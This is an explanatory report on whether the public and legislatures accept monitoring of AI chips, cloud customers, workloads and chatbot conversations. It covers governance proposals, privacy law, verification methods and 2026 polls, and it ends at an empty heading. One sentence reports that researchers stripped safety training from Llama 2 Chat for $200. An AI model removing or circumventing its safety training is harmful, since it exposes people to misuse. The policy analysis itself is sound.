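# Public and Political Acceptance of Monitoring AI Compute and Access to AI Models

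## What would be monitored, and by whom

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence depend on monitoring who owns powerful chips, who rents them, what those customers compute and who uses the resulting models. Supporters cite safety and national security, while critics object mainly on grounds of privacy. Whether the public and legislatures accept monitoring depends a good deal on which kind they have in mind, since tracking a crate of processors is very different from reading a teenager's conversation with a chatbot. Researchers have seldom asked people about AI computing directly, so some of the evidence comes from older disputes over encryption, bank records and private messages.

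### Why chips are easier to watch than software

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). During training, thousands of linked chips process text, images or other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. One training run uses far more compute than one answer, but there are so many answers that inference uses more compute in total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload.

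Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators can govern AI more effectively through compute than through data, algorithms or finished models, mostly because of compute's physical properties. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size that Amazon had announced by early 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Its owner needs building permits, a large power connection and a hall that can cover several football fields. The owner can also cut off users' access, and two customers cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time. Only a few firms in the world can make the most advanced chips, so a government has few companies to approach.

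A trained model, by contrast, is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

A satellite photograph shows a data center but not whether the machines inside are training a language model or serving web pages. Most large data centers do a good deal of work unrelated to AI. To find out what the machines are doing, a government needs information from the data center's operator.

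### Four levels of monitoring

The proposals fall into four levels, ranked by how much they reveal about individual people. The lowest covers the location of chips. The chipmaker and its resellers know who bought each processor, and the data center operator knows where it sits. Location verification would let the chipmaker or a government confirm that the chip has stayed there, through software that reports its position or an inspector who counts the machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run such software, which US officials could use for audits. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international registry in which producers and resellers would record every transfer of a high-end chip. Whoever kept the registry would learn who holds each chip but not what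 it computes. Even so, Sastry and colleagues ask how an oppressive government might misuse the records, and whether small buyers could stay outside the system.

The next level concerns who rents the chips. Most AI developers own few or no chips and rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government apply "know your customer" (KYC) rules to these providers, like those for banks. Providers would have to identify their largest customers, keep records, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. The government would see only some of the information providers hold on customers' identities and compute use. Other countries would ideally run matching schemes. Providers already know how much each customer uses because they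 bill by the chip-hour, so Egan and Heim say that controls on cloud access need no privacy trade-off. But passing a customer's name and usage to a government agency would still be a new disclosure, and it is the one that a wary customer would mind.

Workload monitoring goes further and identifies the kind of computation a customer runs. An operator might distinguish training from inference, or AI from weather forecasting, without reading any of the customer's data. This is technically difficult because a chip receives only very low-level instructions, and Sastry and colleagues warn that crude attempts to interpret customers' workloads could be disastrous for privacy and human rights. They would rather start with information the operator already has, such as the total volume of compute, which is enough to rule out some kinds of training. A government could receive the classification without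 the underlying data, as could an international inspectorate if states ever agreed to limit large training runs and wanted to check on one another.

The top level is content monitoring, in which people or software read what users write to a model and what it answers. The company that serves the model is best placed to do this, and a government would see whatever the company reported or had to hand over. Companies already collect much of the data needed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed large AI vendors' documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI's developer platform kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers could apply to have their content excluded. Google's standard period was 90 days. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. Such monitoring does not cover people who download an open model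 and run it at home.

Laws do not address these levels in order from lowest to highest. The table shows the main national or EU-wide legal position in early December 2026. China regulates AI through many instruments. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services bear directly on this question.

| What someone would observe | United States | European Union | China |
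|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | No general duty to track location yet. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, would require tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | The AI Act contains no such duty | The Interim Measures deal with services, not with the location of chips |
| Who rents them | An export rule of November 2026 makes suppliers check who the customers of overseas data centers are | The AI Act's compute threshold binds the model's developer, not the firm that rents out the chips | The Cybersecurity Law requires real names for many network services, whatever the amount of compute |
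| What kind of computation runs | The federal duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations is no longer in force | Developers of models above 10^25 operations have extra duties, including notice to the European Commission | Public AI services able to sway opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing, whatever compute they used |
| What users ask | Companies scan under their own policies, not under a general federal duty | The compute threshold creates no duty to monitor users | Providers that discover unlawful content or use must act on it and report it |

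American rules mostly cover chips and foreign customers, while Chinese rules start with the user and the content. The levels also overlap. The American export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is about who the customer is, but it exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and posts for online shops and social media. A company that relies on the exemption has to file with the Bureau, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a rule about identity also requires some companies to declare what their computation is for.

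### How many people a threshold touches

Rules on training usually set a training threshold, an amount of compute above which the developer must report a run or submit to checks. A threshold such as 10^26 operations is easier to understand when converted into the number of chips and days a run would take.

Suppose that one chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is an assumption, roughly 40 percent of the theoretical peak of an H100, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Then:

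10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A run at the 10^26 threshold takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or about 29 days on 100,000. It costs close to $140 million at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour. Someone who rented eight chips and ran them continuously would need roughly a thousand years to reach the threshold. The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth as high, but reaching it still takes 10,000 chips about a month.

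A rule that covers only training runs above 10^26 operations affects very few customers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with that much compute. Content monitoring affects every user of the service that does it.

Other thresholds cover smaller customers. The American export rule counts the computing capacity that a data center makes available, not the operations that a customer eventually performs. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export controls use for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s. On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A customer using that many chips would be a substantial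 business, not a home user, but much smaller than the developer of a leading model.

A fixed compute threshold would cover more companies over time. The compute used to train notable models was doubling about every six months when Sastry and colleagues measured it. At that pace, a developer who trains with 10^25 operations today would use 10^26 in about 20 months. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly.

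Ansari raises a harder problem: a model can gain ability after training is over. A developer can let it reason for longer, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. In an illustrative case, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24. If that is right, a regulator who wants to keep up with what models can do has a reason to monitor inference as well as training, and inference involves ordinary users. Ansari accepts that monitoring individual queries affects privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. The technical case for moving beyond thresholds is therefore also a case for moving from measures that affect almost nobody toward ones that affect nearly everybody. Public acceptance of monitoring training does not show that people would accept monitoring of inference.

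### What it means to accept monitoring, and what a poll can measure

A person who tells an interviewer that the government should know where exported AI chips are has stated support for monitoring without having to give anything up. Willingness to live under a measure shows in what people do, such as whether they upload an identity card to keep an account, move to a service that does not ask for one, or stop typing questions about their health. Stated support can be higher or lower than this willingness. Many people, for example, say they dislike a form of data collection and then click through the consent screen.

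Political feasibility, meaning whether a measure can pass and stay in force, may have little to do with either. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a bill on chip sales from the annual defense package. A year later, Eastland reports, congressional leaders agreed to put three measures restricting chips and chipmaking equipment into the next package, while senators were openly angry with the company. This could have happened without any change in public opinion. Measures that are adopted may also not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

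Most of the direct evidence on AI is about stated support and comes from polls. A pollster questions a sample, often about a thousand people, in order to estimate what a whole population thinks. The margin of error expresses how far the estimate may be off merely because chance decided who was in the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95 percent margin is

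1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 200, such as respondents under 30, it is about 7. The difference between two polls of 1,000 has a margin of more than 4 points, so an apparent rise from 52 to 55 percent may be only sampling error. Pollsters also weight answers to match the population, which usually widens these margins, and many recruit from online panels of volunteers, to which the formula applies only loosely.

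The margin of error also doesn't account for the errors that matter most here, which come from how the question is worded. For example, a respondent who answers yes to "Should the government regulate AI?" may be thinking of labels on fake videos, liability when a product does harm, safety tests before release, or jobs. The question does not mention monitoring, who would do it, what information they would keep or for how long, or that the respondent might be monitored.

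Someone could reasonably favour AI regulation and think that a company renting 10,000 AI chips should have to give its name to the government, but oppose having chatbot companies scan what users type and report some of it to the police. A poll that asked only about regulation would count this person as a supporter without showing which measures they support.

Researchers can work around the problem by giving randomly chosen halves of a sample different wordings and comparing the answers. They can also run a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, such as who holds the data, whether a court must approve access, and how long records last. This lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. Both methods still record only what people say, since respondents don't have to hand anything over under the policy they choose.

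## The arguments for and against monitoring AI computation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the broadest argument for surveillance as protection against dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for inventions that did good, or gray, for those that did both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

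His main example is a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is a large part of why so few states have them. For a technology as easy as the imaginary bomb, the argument runs:

1. If invention continues, it will at some point put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups.
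2. Among billions of people, a few would use it whatever the punishment.
3. Once the method is public and the materials are everywhere, neither secrecy nor control of materials will stop them.
4. So a state can prevent catastrophe only if it can catch nearly everyone who starts preparing one, and for that it has to watch everybody closely.

Bostrom treats the first premise as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether we must assume that technology keeps developing. It also objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because even a tiny share of the world's population is a lot of people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause a catastrophe,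 which means at least 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. To keep the expected number of successes below one, states would have to stop more than 99.98 percent of them. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, there would still be 80 such people, and states would have to stop almost 99 percent. The argument therefore leads to watching everybody, since a system that covered half the population would miss about half the attackers.

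Bostrom describes a possible system of full coverage in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software analyzes the feed, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend building it. His paper offers one reason in favor of such powers, which carries weight roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the downsides. He argues that waiting for a visible threat may be too late, because a surveillance system takes years to build. A government could build one early and leave it on standby, but Bostrom concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

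The third premise doesn't fit AI well, at least for now. Unlike glass, the chips that train leading models are not widely available, and Bostrom himself calls restricting materials a great way to deal with some threats whose ingredients are scarce.

### Watching a few data centers

A narrower argument for monitoring starts from the scarcity of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues compare these chips to uranium, which governments and international inspectors track through mines, enrichment plants and reactors using records, serial numbers and site visits, without needing to search people's homes. They estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in models that need enormous amounts of compute, and that compute sits in a small number of identifiable buildings,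 a government can monitor those buildings without monitoring everyone else.

The claim about buildings is well supported, but there are known exceptions to the claim about dangerous abilities. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models might help someone design a weapon.

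The comparison with uranium also fails for finished models. A stolen bomb design still requires enriched uranium, but anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can skip the expensive training. Researchers used $200 and a single graphics chip to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released. The narrow argument therefore covers monitoring large training runs, which protects the public only as long as developers keep the resulting weights secure.

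### An agreement to inspect AI chips worldwide

In the most demanding recent proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept the narrow argument and set very low limits. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build AI far more capable than humans. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that a halt works only if every country keeps to it. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition to enforce a halt, possibly for decades.

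The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, power-use data, informants and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

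At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit therefore makes a banned run impractical outside a monitored facility, but someone who stays within it could still secretly do a run that needs approval. Even so, the limit would affect many university laboratories and young companies that a threshold of 10^26 operations would not.

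Even a limit of 16 chips could be kept only if research on algorithms were also restricted. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, so the coalition would have to lower its limits at the same rate to hold abilities constant. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and would then have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that it would be morally undesirable anyway. They therefore want to restrict the research itself and to check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the public would avoid monitoring while this small group was monitored heavily.

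Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. That comparison will persuade readers who expect such a system soon, but others will see only the new powers. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, though this is unlikely to reassure anyone who objects to that surveillance. They say the political will for the agreement does not exist.

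### The danger of concentrated power

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which publishes on AI and society, thinks controls on AI models could be more dangerous than what they are meant to prevent. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed standards and licensing for developers of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as a computer maker can't guarantee that no customer will email a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee will end up confining the public to a restricted service while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulator fears, those companies will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments, and so will anyone who gets the weights by theft or bribery. Six weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding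 Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had made the more general point that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

This argument applies most directly to licensing. A register of companies that rent 10,000 chips does not stop anyone from renting them, but a government could use it to identify firms to favor, pressure or shut down. Sastry and colleagues see considerable promise in governing compute, but they cite Howard on this danger and accept that central control over it could help powerful companies capture their regulator or help a government suppress dissent.

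On the other hand, only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, with or without monitoring, and without it the government would know less about them. Howard proposes supporting open models and regulating risky uses instead of development. He would hold people liable for harm and make them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Those rules would not require anyone to read private conversations. Still, an authority that polices individual misuse instead of training needs the most personal kind of evidence, a record of what individuals did with the model.

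In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argues that governments will not hold back while their rivals advance, and that trying to make them do so could curtail freedom, block useful inventions and create hostility between nations. He rejects global bans and mass surveillance as "unworkable and unwise" and prefers professional norms, informal agreements and constant contact between governments. He thinks stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. The libertarian Cato Institute also objects to customer identification.

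Whether it is fair to call monitoring "Orwellian" depends on how small a training run the government has to detect. To find a run of 10^26 operations, it needs to monitor only very large data centers. Howard believes an effective limit would also have to cover computers in people's homes. Graphics chips in gaming computers can train models, and he wrote in 2023 that the world's gamers had more computing capacity than the whole AI industry. Volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they have for protein research. Sastry and colleagues, writing in early 2024, considered training this way technically infeasible, though they knew of no fundamental reason it would have to remain so.

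Supporters and opponents of monitoring AI computation both object to policing people's personal computers. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, who has studied how chips could record what they compute, and who calls such policing "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues say much the same. The two sides disagree about whether a limit on large training runs must eventually lead to policing personal computers.

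### Falling compute needs

At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years and 10^22 in a little over eight. A rule meant to keep that ability out of the wrong hands would have to cover smaller and smaller customers, but a rule meant to monitor the leading developers would not, because they keep using more compute even as older abilities require less. Sastry and colleagues rely on this difference when they say that regulators can continue to concentrate on large firms.

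Ansari's point that models can gain ability after training weakens that answer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a Qwen model with only about four billion weights. With extra computation for each answer, it performed on par with larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments should also look at cloud companies, organizations that run AI systems and products built on models, while making society more resilient to attacks. Ansari adds that developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company sees them.

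Eventually, a government has to choose between extending its monitoring to small users and accepting that it can no longer monitor a given ability. Sastry and colleagues would accept the loss, exclude consumer hardware, and use the time gained to prepare defenses with the more powerful systems that large, monitored data centers can run. This spares ordinary users from monitoring, but it means that monitoring mostly provides time to prepare. Anyone who wants permanent prevention will find that inadequate and be tempted by Bostrom's conclusion.

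### When a disclosure violates privacy

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, developed the theory of contextual integrity, which explains why a disclosure can violate privacy even when a company already holds the information. She set it out in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness but not to tell an employer. A flow that breaks the norms needs a justification, and sometimes there is a good one.

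Monitoring where chips are located raises the fewest problems. Companies that export controlled goods already tell the government where those goods are going, and the information is about machines. Location checks, however, replace a single declaration at the time of sale with continuing reports. A small laboratory that bought its chips as ordinary equipment might reasonably mind this more than a large exporter would.

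When cloud providers identify their customers to officials, information that a company gave to get and pay for a service is used to judge whether the company is dangerous. This mostly threatens the norm of commercial confidentiality. AI developers increasingly keep secret how much compute their models took, partly because competitors could use the figure to estimate the cost of catching up, and a leak from a regulator's files could reveal it.

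Workload monitoring produces information that no one had before. Customers expect a cloud company to know which computing resources they rent, but not to examine what they do with them. They want assurance that the company is not copying their data or designs, and a military customer may refuse any outside inspection. A rule requiring providers to inspect workloads would violate that expectation even if the providers told the government very little.

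Content monitoring can change nearly everything about how information flows. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a debt or a marriage may think of it as a private notebook or a kind of counselor. If the company passes the conversation to the police, neither the recipient nor the purpose fits that setting, and people who expect this may stop asking, which is called a chilling effect. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't fully settle such cases, because the norms for chatbots are only a few years old. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a counselor and a company that thinks of it as a public website will disagree about what violates those norms.

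The theory also explains function creep, in which the same information goes to new recipients for new purposes. Bostrom quotes a warning by Sanchez (2013) about cameras in people's homes that officials switch on only with a warrant. The government might respect that rule for years, but a worse government could later use the same cameras. Sastry and colleagues suggest that legislators specify in the statute which information a regulator may request, and add inspectors general and judicial review. These safeguards make misuse harder, though a later legislature can repeal them.

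### What the US Constitution protects

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's home or papers. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). By the same reasoning, a cloud company's invoices, customer names and chip-hour totals are its own business records, and the government can demand them without a warrant.

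*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts emphasized how much the records revealed about a person's life and noted that a phone produces them automatically, so its owner hardly chooses to share them. But he described the decision as narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not address collection for national security.

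A company that rents 10,000 chips resembles the bank customer in *Miller*. It chose to enter a commercial arrangement, and its usage totals reveal little about anyone's private life. Months of a person's chatbot conversations are closer to the phone location records in *Carpenter*, and they also contain the person's own words. A federal appeals court had already required a warrant for stored email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The government could reply that people type their questions deliberately, whereas a phone contacts a tower automatically. Records of when and how often someone used a model, without the content, fall somewhere between the two cases.

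These protections have gaps that matter for AI. The amendment restrains the government, so a company that scans conversations under its own policy and reports a user voluntarily does not normally violate it. If a law forced the company to scan, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. Foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States can seldom invoke the amendment, and American rules on cloud computing largely concern foreign customers. A court ruling that a practice is constitutional also does not make it acceptable to the public. Two years after *Miller*, for example, Congress passed a law giving bank customers some of the protection that the Court had denied them.

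### Checking compliance without seeing the content

Some researchers hope technical methods can avoid much of the conflict over privacy. A regulator checking whether a training run stayed below 10^24 operations needs only a trustworthy yes or no, not the training data or the model. Sastry and colleagues describe the ideal as a single bit of information. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem using "information barriers", which show whether a warhead fits an agreement while hiding its design.

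In one method, remote attestation, each chip uses a built-in secret digital key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and the regulator checks the signature. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a claim about some data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could in principle combine the two by having the chips sign a record of the run and then using a proof to show that the record meets the rule.

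Neither remote attestation nor a proof of what was computed is ready to replace inspectors. Scher and colleagues say that remote attestation is at an early stage and that an owner could defeat it by not updating the chip's built-in software. The agreement they propose would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. A proof also covers only the machines that take part in it, so a developer could do the forbidden work on others. To rule that out while keeping the content of computation private, the regulator needs a complete list of chips and their locations.

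Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but they work only against ordinary users and only if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a capable state that wants to cheat. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that privacy technologies such as encryption, decentralization and synthetic data can help companies get around existing rules or influence future ones. A company that offers a cryptographic certificate instead of an inspection may be protecting its customers, but it may also be keeping out inspectors who would have noticed a different problem.

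If these methods worked perfectly, the privacy objection would be much weaker, since the regulator would learn almost nothing that could leak or embarrass anyone. Howard's objection would remain, because someone would still decide which rule the chips check and what happens when it is broken. The same kind of check could enforce a limit on catastrophic experiments or a ban on models that criticize the government. Reliable verification would also increase the power of whoever sets the rule, because enforcement would become cheap and hard to evade. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use them, and Sastry and colleagues discuss giving several parties a say over risky training runs. Cryptography can enforce such an arrangement, but people would still have to choose the parties and keep them independent of the government.

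## What opinion polls find about AI oversight and chip tracking

Polls in 2026 repeatedly found that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but few pollsters asked about monitoring. An institute that campaigns on AI policy produced the American poll that comes closest to covering chip tracking. The only known representative poll on reporting chatbot users to the authorities is Canadian. All these polls measure stated support.

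### Support for regulation in general

Two university centers asked Americans whether their government does enough to regulate AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports the University of Pennsylvania's results. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the results from the University of Southern California, where the poll was run for a podcast about energy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a poll on the speed of AI development by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) had the state university poll likely voters by telephone. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers an Ipsos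 poll taken just before the midterm elections.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | What the pollster asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 citizens | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8% |
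| Reuters, with Ipsos | Six days to October 5; 3,526 registered voters | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | Yes: 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 7–15; 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 7 in 10 want more from the government |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October; 2,980 adults | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | Too little 76% |

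CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

These polls agree even though they reached people in different ways, which is reassuring. NORC recruits its panel at random, while the Georgia poll used the telephone. Weighting still reduces precision somewhat. AP-NORC's published margin of error is 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, so its 2,140 interviews are about as precise as 1,140 from such a sample. That is more than enough to establish that a majority thinks AI is developing too fast.

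In the University of Southern California poll, 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said the government does too little, as did 73 percent of people who use AI every day.

What respondents want the government to do is much less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the Reuters poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Many people who answer "too little regulation" may therefore be thinking of jobs rather than monitoring.

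Few of the questions mentioned a downside of regulation. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports one that did, in which 68 percent of Canadians said government should heavily regulate AI and technology companies even if that slows development. Three-quarters doubted that any government could keep up with the technology. Slower development would mostly burden companies, but people can also lose some of their own privacy to monitoring, and we can't tell from a question about development whether they would accept that.

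The Georgia poll weakly suggests that many would not. It also asked the same voters about police surveillance cameras, the subject of a local dispute over license plate readers, and 51 percent opposed them while 43 percent were in favor. Nearly 70 percent wanted more AI regulation, so at least about a fifth of the voters must have both wanted it and opposed the cameras. The overlap could be far larger, especially since Democrats were more supportive of regulating AI than Republicans and also more opposed to the cameras.

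### Required review and chip tracking

The most specific questions come from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit in Washington. It describes its work as independent research and polling, but TIME describes it as a group that advocates more caution on AI. Its polls are also used in campaigning. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes an officer of the AI Policy Network who calls for "AI legislation now" and refers to the results as "our polling". An advocacy group can still run a sound poll, and the institute publishes its full wording, but it chooses which questions to ask and what to offer as the alternative.

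*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10–11 through opt-in online panels. Given a choice between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65 percent preferred required review and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models for review voluntarily, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

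Most of the institute's policy questions asked respondents to choose between two positions, each paired with its strongest objection, which is better practice than asking only whether they favor safety. The size of the majority still depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards by 78 percent to 8 over no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. They preferred the same standards by 66 to 21 over a temporary ban on more powerful systems. When asked simply whether they supported national-security testing of the most capable models, 59 percent supported it and 23 percent opposed it. A majority backed oversight in every version, but the proposals differed as well as the wording, so wording alone does not explain the whole range of results.

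Required review would apply to a few developers. It implies some monitoring, because the government would have to know who was training a highly capable model, usually by setting a training threshold. Nothing in the question suggests that anyone would check a cloud company's customers or read what users write.

The institute's most popular measure is even less specific. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The institute notes that such a switch could rely on licenses and checks on specialized chips, cut off access to a model, or control a data center's power supply. It did not specify a method in its question, so the result does not show that 86 percent support monitoring chips.

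Results by age also need caution because two polls disagree. In the institute's sample, the share of voters more concerned than excited about AI rises from 41 percent among those under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and older. An AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found the opposite, with people under 30 more concerned than those over 60. The two polls asked different questions and recruited respondents differently, and each of the institute's age groups contains only a few hundred people.

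On June 18 the AI Policy Institute asked another 1,023 likely voters about three bills on AI chips. According to its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), 60 percent supported the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips, while 15 percent opposed it and the rest took no side. Sixty-six percent backed the bill to increase congressional oversight of chip exports, and 63 percent backed the bill to make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

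The institute's release says the Chip Security Act would require exporters to add "security checks" and report signs that chips were going to banned countries or users. This description is hard to object to. "Banned" implies that the recipients should not have the chips, and "security checks" could mean something as simple as a lock on a crate. The description doesn't mention privacy, cost, or that the checks could track where a legitimate buyer keeps its chips. If respondents read something similar, they were mostly judging whether it should be harder to smuggle chips to hostile countries.

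The party figures support this reading. Among Republicans, 68 percent favored the bill, compared with 57 percent of Democrats, although Democrats usually support AI regulation more than Republicans do. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, also concludes that voters see advanced chips mainly as a national security issue.

A fuller description of the bill might not lower support much on privacy grounds, because the owners of exported chips are mostly companies abroad. Concerns about expense, lost sales and foreign buyers switching suppliers could matter more. A pollster could test this by including those objections in the question for half the sample. For now, the 60 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of support among people first hearing of the bill, but it does not reliably predict support after opponents had advertised against it.

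### Cloud customers and chatbot conversations

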